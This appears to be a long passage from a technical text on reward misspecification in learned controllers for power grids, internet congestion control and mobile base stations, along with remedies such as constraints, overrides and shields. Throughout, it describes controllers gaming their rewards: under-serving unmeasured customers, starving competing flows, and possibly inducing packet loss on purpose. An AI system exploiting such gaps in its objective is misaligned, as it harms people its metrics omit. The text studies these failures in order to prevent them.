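In these simulators, a load is the total demand at a substation. Individual customers are beyond it, on the distribution grid, where a controller's main task is usually to keep voltage within a permitted band. Voltage tends to fall along a line as customers draw power and to rise where solar panels feed power in. Many distribution grids have live voltage readings at only a few points, and household meter readings may arrive too late for the controller to use.

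A typical reward penalises voltages outside the allowed range and energy lost in the wires. In a simulator, it can include every customer because the voltage at each point is known, but on a real grid it can include only points with a timely measurement or a good estimate.

Suppose the band runs from 95% to 105% of the nominal voltage, the last live sensor reads 97%, and a house further along the line is always two points lower, just within the band. If the reward also favours lower energy use, the controller may reduce the voltage, since some appliances then draw less power. It can lower the voltage by two points before the sensor reading reaches the limit. The log would still show full compliance, but the house would receive 93%, and its lights might dim or its motors run hot. This resembles the chiller plant's supply-water problem, except that here the reading is accurate but comes from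 the wrong place.

On a sunny afternoon, the sensor may instead read too low. It may show 104% of nominal voltage while a house with solar panels is at 106%, and the inverter connecting the panels to the grid may reduce their output or shut down. The owner then loses income, but a reward based on the sensor does not include that loss. Households at the far end of a line are likely to suffer most from both problems.

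Transformers often adjust voltage with a tap changer, a mechanical switch that selects a different point on the winding. Conventional controllers usually wait until the voltage has been off target for some time before moving the switch. The delay prevents needless wear, but an engineer who copies only the voltage target into a reward could easily overlook that purpose. A learned controller that moved the tap every five minutes would make 288 moves a day, or about 105,000 a year, for perhaps a slightly smoother voltage.

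Omissions from the reward are harder to correct when the grid includes batteries. If the reward covers only voltage and losses, it doesn't penalize the wear from charging and discharging, and the controller may also leave the battery empty when an outage begins. Designers can add a fixed penalty for each kilowatt-hour that passes through the battery. But deep cycles and high temperatures generally age a battery more than gentle use, so a fixed penalty only roughly approximates the ageing.

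### What happened when regulators rewarded utilities for saving money

Human-run electricity companies have faced a similar reward. Under traditional regulation, a utility could recover its approved costs from customers, so it had little reason to reduce them. Incentive regulation, such as a price cap, lets the company keep some of the savings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory suggests that such a company may also cut work that protects service.

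In *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution*, Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) compared the reliability of utilities with and without incentive regulation, using data on 78 major US utilities from 1993 to 1999. They used two standard measures of reliability, the total time per year that the average customer spends without power and the number of interruptions the average customer experiences.

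Incentive regulation was associated with significantly longer outages, but not with a clear increase in their number. A plausible reason is that a company can save money quickly by employing fewer repair crews, which lengthens each outage, while the number of faults depends more on weather and on equipment installed years earlier. Regulators did not assign the schemes at random, so other differences between the utilities may explain part of the result.

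Some of the schemes included explicit standards for service quality, which offset the increase in outage duration. This supports adding a neglected dimension to the specification, at least when it is already measured. Outage duration was recorded during those years, but many schemes attached no financial consequence to letting it grow.

A standard based on the average customer can still hide neglect, just as an average over rooms can. If ten customers out of a thousand lose power for 100 hours in a year and the others have no outages, the average is only one hour. If those ten are at the end of a remote line, a company trying to lower the average at the least cost may help them last.

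## Communication networks

A computer sending data over the internet usually cannot count the other users of a link or find out what service they get, whereas an electricity company can count every customer who loses power, even if its quality standard then averages them. In congestion control, the task of deciding how fast each sender transmits, a sender can therefore do well on everything it measures by taking capacity from other users. Mobile operators that switch off base stations to save energy are responsible for every user in the area, but their records may leave out the people they have stopped serving.

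### Aurora's reward covers one sender

When several computers send data through the same link, packets wait in a buffer, and a full buffer discards the excess. Engineers call each stream from a sender to a receiver a flow. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender uses the acknowledgements to adjust its sending rate. Most senders use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). By default, Linux uses a version called CUBIC, which cuts the sending rate sharply whenever a packet is lost.

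Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, replaced these rules with a learned controller called Aurora. After each short interval, Aurora receives three numbers: how fast latency (the delay packets experience) is changing, how high it is compared with the lowest value so far, and how many packets the sender has sent for each one acknowledged. From the last few sets of numbers, it raises or lowers the sending rate by up to about 2.5%. The reward in training was

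$$10\times\text{throughput}-1000\times\text{latency}-2000\times\text{loss},$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent.

Aurora trained in a simulator with a single sender, on links that carried 100 to 500 packets per second, but performed well on links more than twenty times faster. It learned to distinguish random losses, such as those on a poor wireless connection, from losses caused by congestion. CUBIC slows down for both. When 1% of packets disappeared at random on a 30 Mbps link, CUBIC left much of the link unused, while Aurora used nearly all of it.

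Suppose that Aurora shares a link of 500 packets per second with another user. If each sends 250, with a latency of 0.1 seconds and no loss, Aurora's reward is 2,500 − 100 = 2,400. If Aurora raises its throughput to 450, latency might rise to 0.3 seconds and loss to 5%. The reward is then 4,500 − 300 − 100 = 4,100, although the other user's throughput has fallen by at least four-fifths. The extra delay and loss lower Aurora's reward only as much as losing 30 packets per second of its own throughput would. The other user's throughput does not appear in the formula, so the reward would be the same if that user had finished sending and disconnected.

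The three inputs to a deployed Aurora also do not distinguish a sender with its own link from one sharing a larger link. A sender that gets 10 Mbps may have a 10 Mbps link to itself or half of a 20 Mbps link, and the acknowledgements can look much the same in both cases. The sender therefore does not measure fairness. The main comparisons by Jay and colleagues did not test it either, because they used one sender at a time.

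Jay and colleagues warn that Aurora has a significant chance of behaving unfairly. A controller trained without other traffic does not learn to take other users into account. Jay and colleagues add that training Aurora alongside TCP with the same reward could make matters worse, because Aurora might learn to cause packet loss on purpose so that TCP would back off.

The reward also omits jitter, the variation in delay. Because the latency penalty is linear, a delay that swings between 50 and 150 milliseconds incurs the same penalty as a steady 100. Xing and Shahzad (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Application-Specific TCP Congestion-Control*, point out that cloud gaming needs low jitter as well as low latency, while file transfers mainly need throughput. Their system lets each application set its own objective. A sender can at least measure jitter itself.

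### Jain's fairness index

Researchers usually measure how evenly flows share a link with Jain's fairness index, from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984). For $n$ users with throughputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

$$J=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

If two flows get 75 and 25 Mbps, the index is $100^2/\left(2\times(75^2+25^2)\right)=0.8$. Equal shares score 1, and a two-to-one split scores 0.9. If one flow gets all the bandwidth, the index is 0.5, the lowest value possible with two flows. With $n$ flows, the minimum is $1/n$.

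The index measures only equality. Two flows that each get 1 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link also score 1, so interpreting the index requires knowing total throughput. The index can also stay high when a small group gets no service. If 95 users share a link equally and five get nothing, the index is 0.95, about the same as when two users split a link 61 to 39.

### Adding fairness to the reward

Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, tested several Aurora flows on one 80 Mbps link and found that Aurora left the other flows no bandwidth at all. They blame the reward, and their own controller, Astraea, has a reward that covers every flow on the link:

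$$R=c_0R_{\text{thr}}-c_1R_{\text{lat}}-c_2R_{\text{loss}}-c_3R_{\text{fair}}-c_4R_{\text{stab}}.$$

$R_{\text{thr}}$ is the total throughput of all flows as a share of the link's capacity. All the flows receive the same reward, so none gains by taking bandwidth from another. But a monopoly would score as well as equal sharing on this term, which is why the reward also needs a fairness term. $R_{\text{lat}}$ and $R_{\text{loss}}$ penalise delay and loss. $R_{\text{stab}}$ measures how much each flow's throughput varies over recent intervals, relative to its average. The fairness penalty is

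$$R_{\text{fair}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(\bar x_i-\mu)^2}{n\left(\sum_i\bar x_i\right)^2}},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the recent average throughput of flow $i$ and $\mu$ is the mean of these averages over all flows.

Liao and colleagues chose this penalty over Jain's index because the index hardly changes when shares are nearly equal. A split of 51 to 49 lowers Jain's index by just 0.0004 but raises their penalty by 0.01, so training still has a clear signal. For a split of 60 to 40, the index falls by 0.04 and the formula gives a penalty of 0.10. They report 0.19, which is closer to the result of dividing by the mean throughput instead of the total.

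With five flows, the formula as printed gives a penalty of 0.10 when one flow gets nothing and the other four share equally, the same penalty as for a 60–40 split between two flows. Dividing by the mean would give 0.5 for the starved flow and 0.2 for the 60–40 split, which is much closer to how most people would judge the two cases. A reward that includes a fairness term can therefore still give fairness an unintended weight.

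Computing the reward requires data from every flow, which is available only in training. Astraea trains two neural networks while running two to five flows at once. The critic network receives the speeds of the fastest and slowest flows, the number of flows and the capacity of the link, and learns to predict future reward. The actor network receives only what a single sender can measure, and learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. After training, each sender runs a copy of the actor without the critic.

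An actor can behave fairly without information about the other flows if all of them follow the same suitable rule. For example, every sender might slow down more at a given delay if its own rate is high. Two flows on the same link have roughly the same queue, so the faster one would slow down more until their rates were equal. Astraea's networks are hard to interpret and may not work like this. Such a rule would also depend on what counts as a high rate or a long delay, and an actor trained on a limited range of links would learn this only for that range.

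### Fairness outside the training range

Liao and colleagues report an average Jain fairness index of 0.991 for flows that all ran Astraea. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) independently tested Astraea, three other learning-based controllers and two conventional ones, CUBIC and Google's BBRv3. Their experiments took 404 hours and covered 6,270 flows on an emulated network, which ran real network software over artificial links.

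Astraea was trained on links of 40 to 160 Mbps with round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds. Within that range, two Astraea flows shared a link very evenly. Fairness declined when both flows had round-trip times of 160 to 200 milliseconds, and on links slower than those used in training. It held when only one of two flows was outside the training range. In a test with four flows at 200 milliseconds, Astraea quickly settled into a stable but very unfair division in which the first flow to start took most of the link.

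Mazilu and colleagues found that Astraea still used the available capacity effectively in conditions far outside its training range, even where it no longer shared that capacity fairly. The qualities that a sender can measure therefore held up, while fairness, which it cannot measure, got worse. A company that deployed Astraea on long-distance links and monitored its own throughput and delay could see good figures from the flows that started first, while later flows got very little capacity.

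Mazilu and colleagues also found a possible reason why the original results looked so good. The published configuration files turn on fair queueing, which makes the link serve each flow in turn and so pushes the flows towards equal shares whatever the senders do. The researchers cannot be certain that fair queueing was active in the original experiments, but without it, Astraea's fairness inside the training range was very good rather than exceptional.

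Astraea's training rewarded fairness among copies of itself, so competition with other controllers is a separate difficulty. CUBIC keeps speeding up until the buffer is full. Astraea slows down as the delay grows, so with a large buffer it can end up with almost no throughput. With a very small buffer, the delay never grows enough to slow Astraea down this much, and one Astraea flow competing with several CUBIC flows got at least ten times the throughput of an average CUBIC flow.

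The conventional controllers were not consistently fair either. CUBIC divides a link unevenly when flows have different round-trip times, whereas Astraea divided it almost equally. BBRv3 often took most of the bandwidth from CUBIC. Replacing conventional controllers with Astraea could therefore improve fairness on some links and reduce it on others. Astraea had not been trained on links whose capacity and round-trip time changed every ten seconds. On those links it used less than half of the available capacity, partly because it responded to a longer route as if it were congestion.

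### Smaller changes to Aurora

Astraea needed a new training system. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a university course report from May 2026, tried to make Aurora fairer with smaller changes. They tested three:

- a penalty in the reward when a flow exceeds its estimated fair share
- two added observations, the estimated number of competing flows and the flow's own share of capacity
- a loss penalty four times as large.

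They first ran each modified controller against an unmodified Aurora flow and then against CUBIC. The table gives average results over 50 simulated episodes.

| Controller | Jain index with unmodified Aurora | Jain index with CUBIC | Throughput relative to CUBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Aurora | 0.901 | 0.621 | 9.5 times |
| Fair-share penalty | 0.876 | 0.583 | 13.0 times |
| Added observations | 0.863 | 0.600 | 11.4 times |
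| Larger loss penalty | 0.873 | 0.722 | 5.2 times |

Mbrice and Liu conclude that modest reward shaping, the first of the three changes, achieves the best fairness. It scored highest of the three, but two unmodified Aurora flows scored slightly higher. The differences in the second column are small compared with the variation between episodes, and each controller was trained only once, so the experiment gives no good evidence that any of the changes made Aurora fairer to other Aurora flows. The larger loss penalty does appear to help against CUBIC.

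Increasing the fair-share penalty did not reliably increase fairness. The fairness index rose from 0.806 to 0.876 as the penalty's weight increased from 0.5 to 2, but fell to 0.638 at a weight of 5, where the modified flow took 3.1 Mbps and the other flow got 0.4 Mbps. Mbrice and Liu suggest that the controller learned to speed up early. In their tests, the first flow had the link to itself for 50 steps, so it could take capacity then and keep it afterwards. Each weight had one training run, so an unlucky run could also explain the drop.

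The penalty may have a more basic flaw. The designers wanted to penalise unfairness, but a single sender's data allowed them to penalise only speed. As described, a flow estimates the link's capacity from its own sending rate and acknowledgements. A flow that delivers 400 packets per second with little loss will therefore estimate a capacity of about 400, whether it is filling a 400-packet link or using half of an 800-packet link. With two flows, it will estimate its fair share at about 200 in both cases and receive the same penalty for hogging the link as for sharing it equally.

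The index of 0.901 for unmodified Aurora also seems inconsistent with Liao and colleagues' result, in which Aurora left other flows no bandwidth. The difference in test links is a more likely explanation than the one Mbrice and Liu give. Their flows shared about 3.5 Mbps, which is inside Aurora's training range, while Liao and colleagues used an 80 Mbps link with a large buffer. Mbrice and Liu think that random packet loss of up to 5% in training made their version more cautious, but Jay and colleagues trained the original with the same range of loss. Controllers trained with the same reward can evidently treat other users very differently under different conditions.

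The comparison with CUBIC also shows that an unequal split of throughput does not necessarily mean a comparable harm. Unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times CUBIC's throughput, but CUBIC lost only 24% on average compared with having the link to itself. CUBIC probably handled the random losses badly and would have left much of the capacity unused anyway. The 24% is more relevant to deciding whether to deploy Aurora, because it compares the other user's service with what it would have been without Aurora.

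### Putting base stations to sleep

In mobile networks, the controller belongs to the operator, and its reward can cover all the users the operator knows about. *Energy-Efficient Sleep Mode Optimization in 5G mmWave Networks* (Masrur, Güvenç and López-Pérez, 2025) reports that base stations account for 60 to 80% of a network's energy use, and that their traffic is below a tenth of its peak for 30% of the time on weekdays. Switching off lightly used stations or some of their antennas can therefore save a lot of energy.

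Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Saving in Multi-Cell Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated a 5G network with traffic patterns from a Swedish operator. Every 20 milliseconds, a learned controller at each station chooses one of three sleep levels or stays awake, and can switch four antennas on or off. The deepest sleep uses 29% of normal power but takes 100 milliseconds to wake from, which is already twice the time allowed for delivering data in a call or an online game. All the stations share one reward, which for the smaller of two simulated networks was

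$$R=4\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k-P.$$

$P$ is the network's average power use and $\xi_k$ is a score for user $k$. If time runs out before all of the user's data has arrived, the score is minus the fraction that did not arrive, so a user who gets nothing scores −1. If everything arrives in time, the score is a bonus of at most 0.005.

The bonus is sensibly small, so the controller can't make up for one failed request by speeding up a few users who already have good service. But like a comfort score averaged over rooms, this average can hide one badly served person. If one user in 100 gets nothing, the reward falls by 0.04, the same as if every user lost 1% of their data.

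In a network of 19 stations, the better of two versions of the controller used about 8.7% less power in quiet hours than a simple rule that put idle stations into light sleep. Both versions delivered a higher total data rate than the simple rule, partly because sleeping stations cause less interference, but they also dropped a larger share of the requested data. Cai and colleagues consider the extra losses acceptable. Their figures are for the network as a whole, so they don't show whether these losses affected everyone occasionally or repeatedly affected people far from any active station.

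Masrur and colleagues assess service separately for each user. A user is satisfied if their data rate stays above a set fraction $\alpha$ of what it would be with every station on, and the share of satisfied users must exceed a threshold $\beta$. They maximise the data delivered per unit of energy, subject to this constraint.

If $\beta$ is 0.95, this protects most users from a small average loss, but up to 5% of users can have any rate, including zero. The objective also rewards using that allowance. Suppose a network delivers 1,000 Mbps for 3,000 watts, and one 300-watt station serves five remote users who together get 10 Mbps. Without the station, the network delivers 990 Mbps for 2,700 watts, so its energy efficiency rises by 10% while those five users lose service.

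The definition of satisfaction has weaknesses too. A user who gets 0.5 Mbps with every station on counts as satisfied at 0.45 Mbps if $\alpha$ is 0.8, although both rates are poor. A simulator can calculate the rate with every station on, but a live network has to estimate it while some stations are asleep.

Masrur and colleagues also report the tenth percentile of throughput, the rate that 90% of users exceed, which was 8.5 Mbps with their controller. This figure is more informative about poorly served users than an average, but it does not show how the worst-served 5% fared. By comparison, their survey lists 9 of 17 previous studies as having no measure of service quality.

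### Users who disappear from the average

Cai and colleagues' simulator counts users whom no station serves, scoring each one −1. It can do this because it creates every user. A real station detects only phones within its coverage, and a phone with no signal cannot send a request that the network could record as failed.

If users who lose their connection also drop out of the operator's data, the controller could earn more reward for cutting them off than for serving them badly. Suppose 90 users get their data just in time and score 0, while ten at the edge of the network receive only half of theirs and score −0.5. The average is −0.05. If the nearest station then enters sleep mode and the ten lose their connection, the average across all 100 users falls to −0.10, but the recorded average, which covers only the remaining 90, rises to 0. In the simulated motorway merge, by contrast, the stopped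 cars still counted towards the average speed.

How often this happens depends on what each operator records, and neither simulation tests this. Users who lose their connection usually leave some record. Neighbouring stations may pick up some of them, and many phones can store a report of a dropped connection and send it once they reconnect. Operators can also ask some phones to log signal strength while idle, or drive through an area with test equipment. But these data arrive late and cover only some phones and places, so a controller that acts every 20 milliseconds cannot use them directly. Operators could use them as an oversight metric or summarise them over longer periods. Reward machines, which make the reward depend on past service, may be useful for the latter.

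The two tasks therefore need different remedies. Researchers who train a congestion controller can measure fairness exactly, because they run all the flows. A better reward can help as long as the deployed controller meets conditions like those in training. In other conditions, the operator of the shared link can still compare the flows passing through it and use fair queueing to give them equal turns, without relying on senders to share the link fairly.

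Nothing equivalent exists for a phone without a signal, because it produces no traffic to compare or protect. A rewritten reward will still omit these users if it draws on the same records. The operator first needs evidence from another source, and one fairly cheap way to get it would be to wake a sleeping station at random times and count the connecting phones that no other station was serving.

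## Constraints and overrides for known quality dimensions

An operator that wakes a sleeping base station and counts the phones that connect can measure a previously unmeasured dimension of service quality, even if the count is late and incomplete. The operator must still build that measurement into the specification by adding it to the reward with a weight, setting a limit that training must respect, or putting a fixed rule around the learned controller. These methods can produce quite different service from the same sensor.

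### A price or a limit

The simplest method is a fixed penalty weight. Let $\ell_t$ be the energy cost of step $t$ and $c_t$ the shortfall in quality, such as the number of degrees by which a room is outside its comfort band. The reward is

$$r_t=-\ell_t-w\,c_t.$$

The weight $w$ works as a price. Suppose it is €0.50 per kelvin-hour (one degree outside the band for one hour). On a mild day, avoiding a kelvin-hour costs €0.20 in electricity, so the controller heats the room. In a cold spell it costs €0.80, so the controller earns more reward by letting the room cool. The controller is following its reward correctly, but the room gets cold when the occupants most need heating.

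A constrained Markov decision process uses a limit instead. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$ and a bound $d$, and the task becomes

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma_c^{t}c_t\right]\le d.$$

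Here $J_r$ is the expected return under a reward that now covers only energy, and $J_c$ is the expected discounted total of the violations. The designer decides how much discomfort is acceptable, say ten kelvin-hours a fortnight, and the algorithm determines how heavily to penalize it.

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the Lagrange-multiplier method combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-d\right),\qquad\lambda\ge 0.$$

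Training then repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy for a while with the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed, as if it were a penalty weight.
2. Estimate the policy's expected total violation $\hat J_c$, usually with a second neural network called a cost critic.
3. Add $\eta(\hat J_c-d)$ to $\lambda$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and keep the result between zero and a cap $\lambda_{\max}$.

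Suppose the bound $d$ is 10, the step size $\eta$ is 0.05 and the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1. If the estimated violation is 16, $\lambda$ rises to 1.3. If the policy trained with this larger multiplier reduces the violation to 8, $\lambda$ falls to 1.2. The multiplier stops changing when the violation equals the bound.

The method offers less protection than the word "constraint" suggests. The multiplier stops changing when training ends, so the finished policy is only one that does well under a fixed penalty weight. The bound also applies to an expected total, so a policy can meet it with very cold rooms in January and perfect ones in April. The main advantage is in choosing the number, because most facility managers could probably say how many cold hours they would accept more easily than what a cold hour is worth. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as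 a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a review of 79 studies of heating and cooling control, which found 68 reward structures whose weights the researchers had chosen by trial.

### The example building with a floor

In the example building, energy saving ($e$), temperature compliance ($t$) and air quality ($h$) share a budget, $e^2+t^2+h^2=75$. A controller that maximises $e+t$ drives air quality to zero, which gives a true total of 12.25. If a rule requires $h$ to be at least 4, air quality takes 16 of the 75 units and leaves 59 for the other two, so the controller ends at $e=t=5.43$ and $h=4$. The true total is then 14.86, close to the maximum of 15 and above the 13.55 of the old rules.

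A penalty weight can lead to the same state. If the controller maximises $e+t+wh$, air quality ends up $w$ times as high as each of the other two, so a weight of about 0.74 also gives (5.43, 5.43, 4). The two methods differ when conditions change, for example if hot weather shrinks the budget from 75 to 50.

| Treatment of air quality | Ordinary day $(e,t,h)$ | True total | Hot day $(e,t,h)$ | True total |
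|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | (6.12, 6.12, 0) | 12.25 | (5, 5, 0) | 10 |
| Weight of 0.74 | (5.43, 5.43, 4) | 14.86 | (4.43, 4.43, 3.27) | 12.13 |
| Floor of 4 every day | (5.43, 5.43, 4) | 14.86 | (4.12, 4.12, 4) | 12.25 |

With a fixed weight on air quality, the controller gives up some air quality on the hot day, whereas a daily floor shifts the whole loss to energy and temperature. A controller trained with the multiplier method on a mixture of both days would end up with a single weight, so it would keep air quality above 4 on ordinary days and let it fall below 4 on hot ones, even if the average met the bound. Holding the floor every day requires a limit that applies at every step.

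A floor can also be too high. On an ordinary day, a floor of 8 would take so much of the budget that the total would fall to 12.69, which is worse than under the old rules.

### Comfort limits for a heat pump

Liebeskind and colleagues compared weights and constraints in a detailed simulation of a Brussels house with a heat pump that heats 192 square metres through the floor. A controller sets how hard the compressor works every 15 minutes. The comfort band is centred on 22.5°C and narrower when the family is at home.

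The experiments compared two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, with model predictive control (MPC), which plans each step by optimising over an explicit model of the house. Each was tested with twelve fixed weights from 0.02 to 2. In the constrained versions, SAC and DDPG used the multiplier method with a bound of zero, which allows no violation, and a multiplier capped at 100. MPC used a weight of 1,000, high enough to act as a strict limit wherever that limit is achievable. The table gives averages over three 14-day test periods outside summer.

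| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, strict limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |

With the smallest weights, the best policy was not to heat at all. The violation was 2,390 kelvin-hours, so the house averaged about 7°C outside its band over the fortnight. Energy use changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. A designer who picks a weight in that range by trial therefore makes a large decision about comfort, perhaps without noticing.

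The multiplier versions used about 30% more energy than the same algorithms with a weight of 2. The violation fell by 43% for SAC and 11% for DDPG, but the DDPG reduction is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

These results do not really test a constraint that the controller can meet. Some episodes started outside the comfort band, and the house has no cooling, so zero violation was impossible. The estimated violation stayed above the bound, and the multiplier rose to its cap of 100 in all ten runs. In effect, the constrained versions had a weight fifty times the largest one in the main comparison, and the result depended on the choice of cap. Liebeskind and colleagues point this out and note that a bound above zero would let the multiplier settle.

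The most useful result for operators is probably the amount of energy needed for the last improvements in comfort. Between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one kelvin-hour took between 0.0004 and 0.003 kWh per square metre, or at most about 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Between a weight of 2 and the multiplier version of SAC, each kelvin-hour avoided took 0.13 kWh per square metre, or about 25 kWh for the house. Very few families would pay for 25 kWh to avoid being one degree too cold for an hour. A strict limit makes sense for preventing frozen pipes, but a modest allowance is usually better for ordinary comfort.

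All the controllers in the table beat the conventional one on comfort, partly because they received exact forecasts of when the band would narrow. The conventional controller did not heat in advance, and half of its violation occurred in the two hours after the band changed.

### An override for carbon dioxide

An override applies at every step and does not depend on what the controller has learned. The simulated air-handling unit mentioned earlier, whose reward covers only temperature, has one for air quality. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs*, describe how it works. The learned controller requests an airflow, and fixed logic calculates how much fresh air the occupants need:

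$$\dot V_{\min}=\frac{G\,N}{C_{\text{limit}}-C_{\text{out}}}.$$

$G$ is the carbon dioxide that one person breathes out, 0.01 litres per second, and $N$ is the number of people. The indoor limit is 1,000 parts per million and the outdoor level is 400. This requires about 17 litres of fresh air per second for each person, or 2.5 cubic metres per second for a full building of 150. The fan delivers either this minimum or the airflow the controller requests, whichever is larger, so the controller can't save energy by turning the fan off.

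If the extra air arrived at the usual temperature, it would overcool the room. The simulation therefore warms the supply air until the total cooling matches the controller's request. A real unit that did this by cooling the air less would also remove less moisture, so the override could make the room more humid while keeping carbon dioxide down. The simulation cannot show this because it gives the supply air a fixed moisture content.

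In the first version, carbon dioxide stayed below about 910 parts per million at busy times. A second version let in extra outdoor air when it was cooler or drier than the indoor air, and otherwise only what the formula required. Cooling energy fell from 2,762 to 2,609 kWh over the simulated day, and carbon dioxide rose until it closely followed the limit of 1,000 parts per million. It stayed within the limit but lost its margin, as air quality did in the example building when it settled at exactly 4. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues credit the second version with the lowest carbon dioxide, but they describe lower levels in the first.

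That margin may have compensated for sensor errors. Suppose the carbon dioxide sensor reads 80 parts per million too low. When it displays 910, the true value is 990 and the air still meets the limit. If a controller holds the displayed value at 1,000, the true value is 1,080 all day. A limit that worked under the old rules may therefore need to be stricter when an optimiser takes over.

A limit for the whole building may also fail to protect individual rooms. Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, explain that one ventilation setting can give most rooms too much fresh air while the most crowded room exceeds its limit. When the language model GPT-5 controlled their simulated four-room system, it used about 7% less electricity than a strong set of conventional rules, but it brought in less outdoor air and met the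 carbon dioxide limit less often. A controller trained with reinforcement learning saved only 4.5% but met both the temperature and carbon dioxide limits more often than the rules did. An override on each room's carbon dioxide would have prevented at least some of GPT-5's savings, probably ones the occupants would not have wanted.

### Shields and rules about time

An override that waits for a reading to reach its limit can act too late. A shield is an override that also blocks actions that might make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

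They write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In it, $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". For closing the valve, the rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the next two seconds. A program combines the rules with a rough model of the tank and finds every state from which the controller can follow the rules, even with the worst inflow and outflow in the model. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of those states. For example, it keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. An override that acted only at 99 litres would either let the tank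 overflow or add wear to the valve.

A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace unsafe actions after the controller chooses them. With replacement, the controller may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The carbon dioxide override has to stay for the same reason, even if the trained controller has never exceeded the limit, because the override is what kept it within the limit.

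The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow the tank.

Researchers can also use temporal logic to test a controller without a shield. *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* (Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2023) starts with the rule that no line in a power grid may be overloaded for more than ten minutes. The controller reads the grid every five minutes, so the paper uses a stricter rule that can be checked from those readings, which is that no line may be overloaded at two readings in a row. Any overload longer than ten minutes would break this rule. The learned controller met the stricter rule with a probability of 0.8912, so its probability of meeting the original rule is at least that high. That still leaves a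 possible failure rate of almost 11%, which few grid operators would accept.

Cheng and colleagues also require that no customer ever loses power. Checking this every five minutes is enough only because they assume that restoring supply takes more than ten minutes. A two-minute interruption could fall between readings and still be long enough to stop a factory's machines.

Other versions of temporal logic directly handle continuous readings and deadlines. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses one for simulated robots that must, for example, reach a place within a set time. A building operator could use similar logic to require that carbon dioxide in a meeting room fall back below 800 parts per million within 20 minutes of a meeting's end.

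### Reward machines for promises about averages

Some service guarantees cover an average over time, such as losing at most 1% of data packets. The current reading does not show whether one more lost packet is acceptable, because that depends on how many the network has already lost. A reward machine provides memory of past losses. It is a small automaton with a set of states, a rule for moving between them after each step, and a reward that depends on the current state. The controller receives the machine's state along with its ordinary readings.

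In *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2026) simulated a base station with four radio units. Each unit can stay awake or enter one of four sleep modes, which last between 71 microseconds and one second. One group of users needs its packets before a deadline and has a promised limit on average packet loss, while the other has a promised minimum average throughput.

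Each promise has its own reward machine with levels from 0 to $L$. At each step, the level changes by $L\rho_t$, rounded to a whole number, where $\rho_t$ is the latest loss rate minus the permitted rate. The level always stays between 0 and $L$, and the penalty at level $l$ is $l/L$. With $L = 10$ and a permitted rate of 10%, a step that loses 40% of packets raises the level from 0 to 3, so the penalty is 0.3. If the next step loses nothing, the level falls to 2 and the penalty to 0.2. Bad service therefore keeps reducing the reward until better service brings the level back to 0.

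If there are too few levels, rounding erases small changes. With ten levels, a loss rate 4 percentage points over the limit changes the level by 0.4, which rounds to zero. The station could therefore exceed the limit by that much at every step without the machine penalizing it. If the permitted rate is only 1%, a perfect step changes the level by −0.1, which also rounds to zero, so the level can rise but not fall. With 100 levels, neither change rounds to zero.

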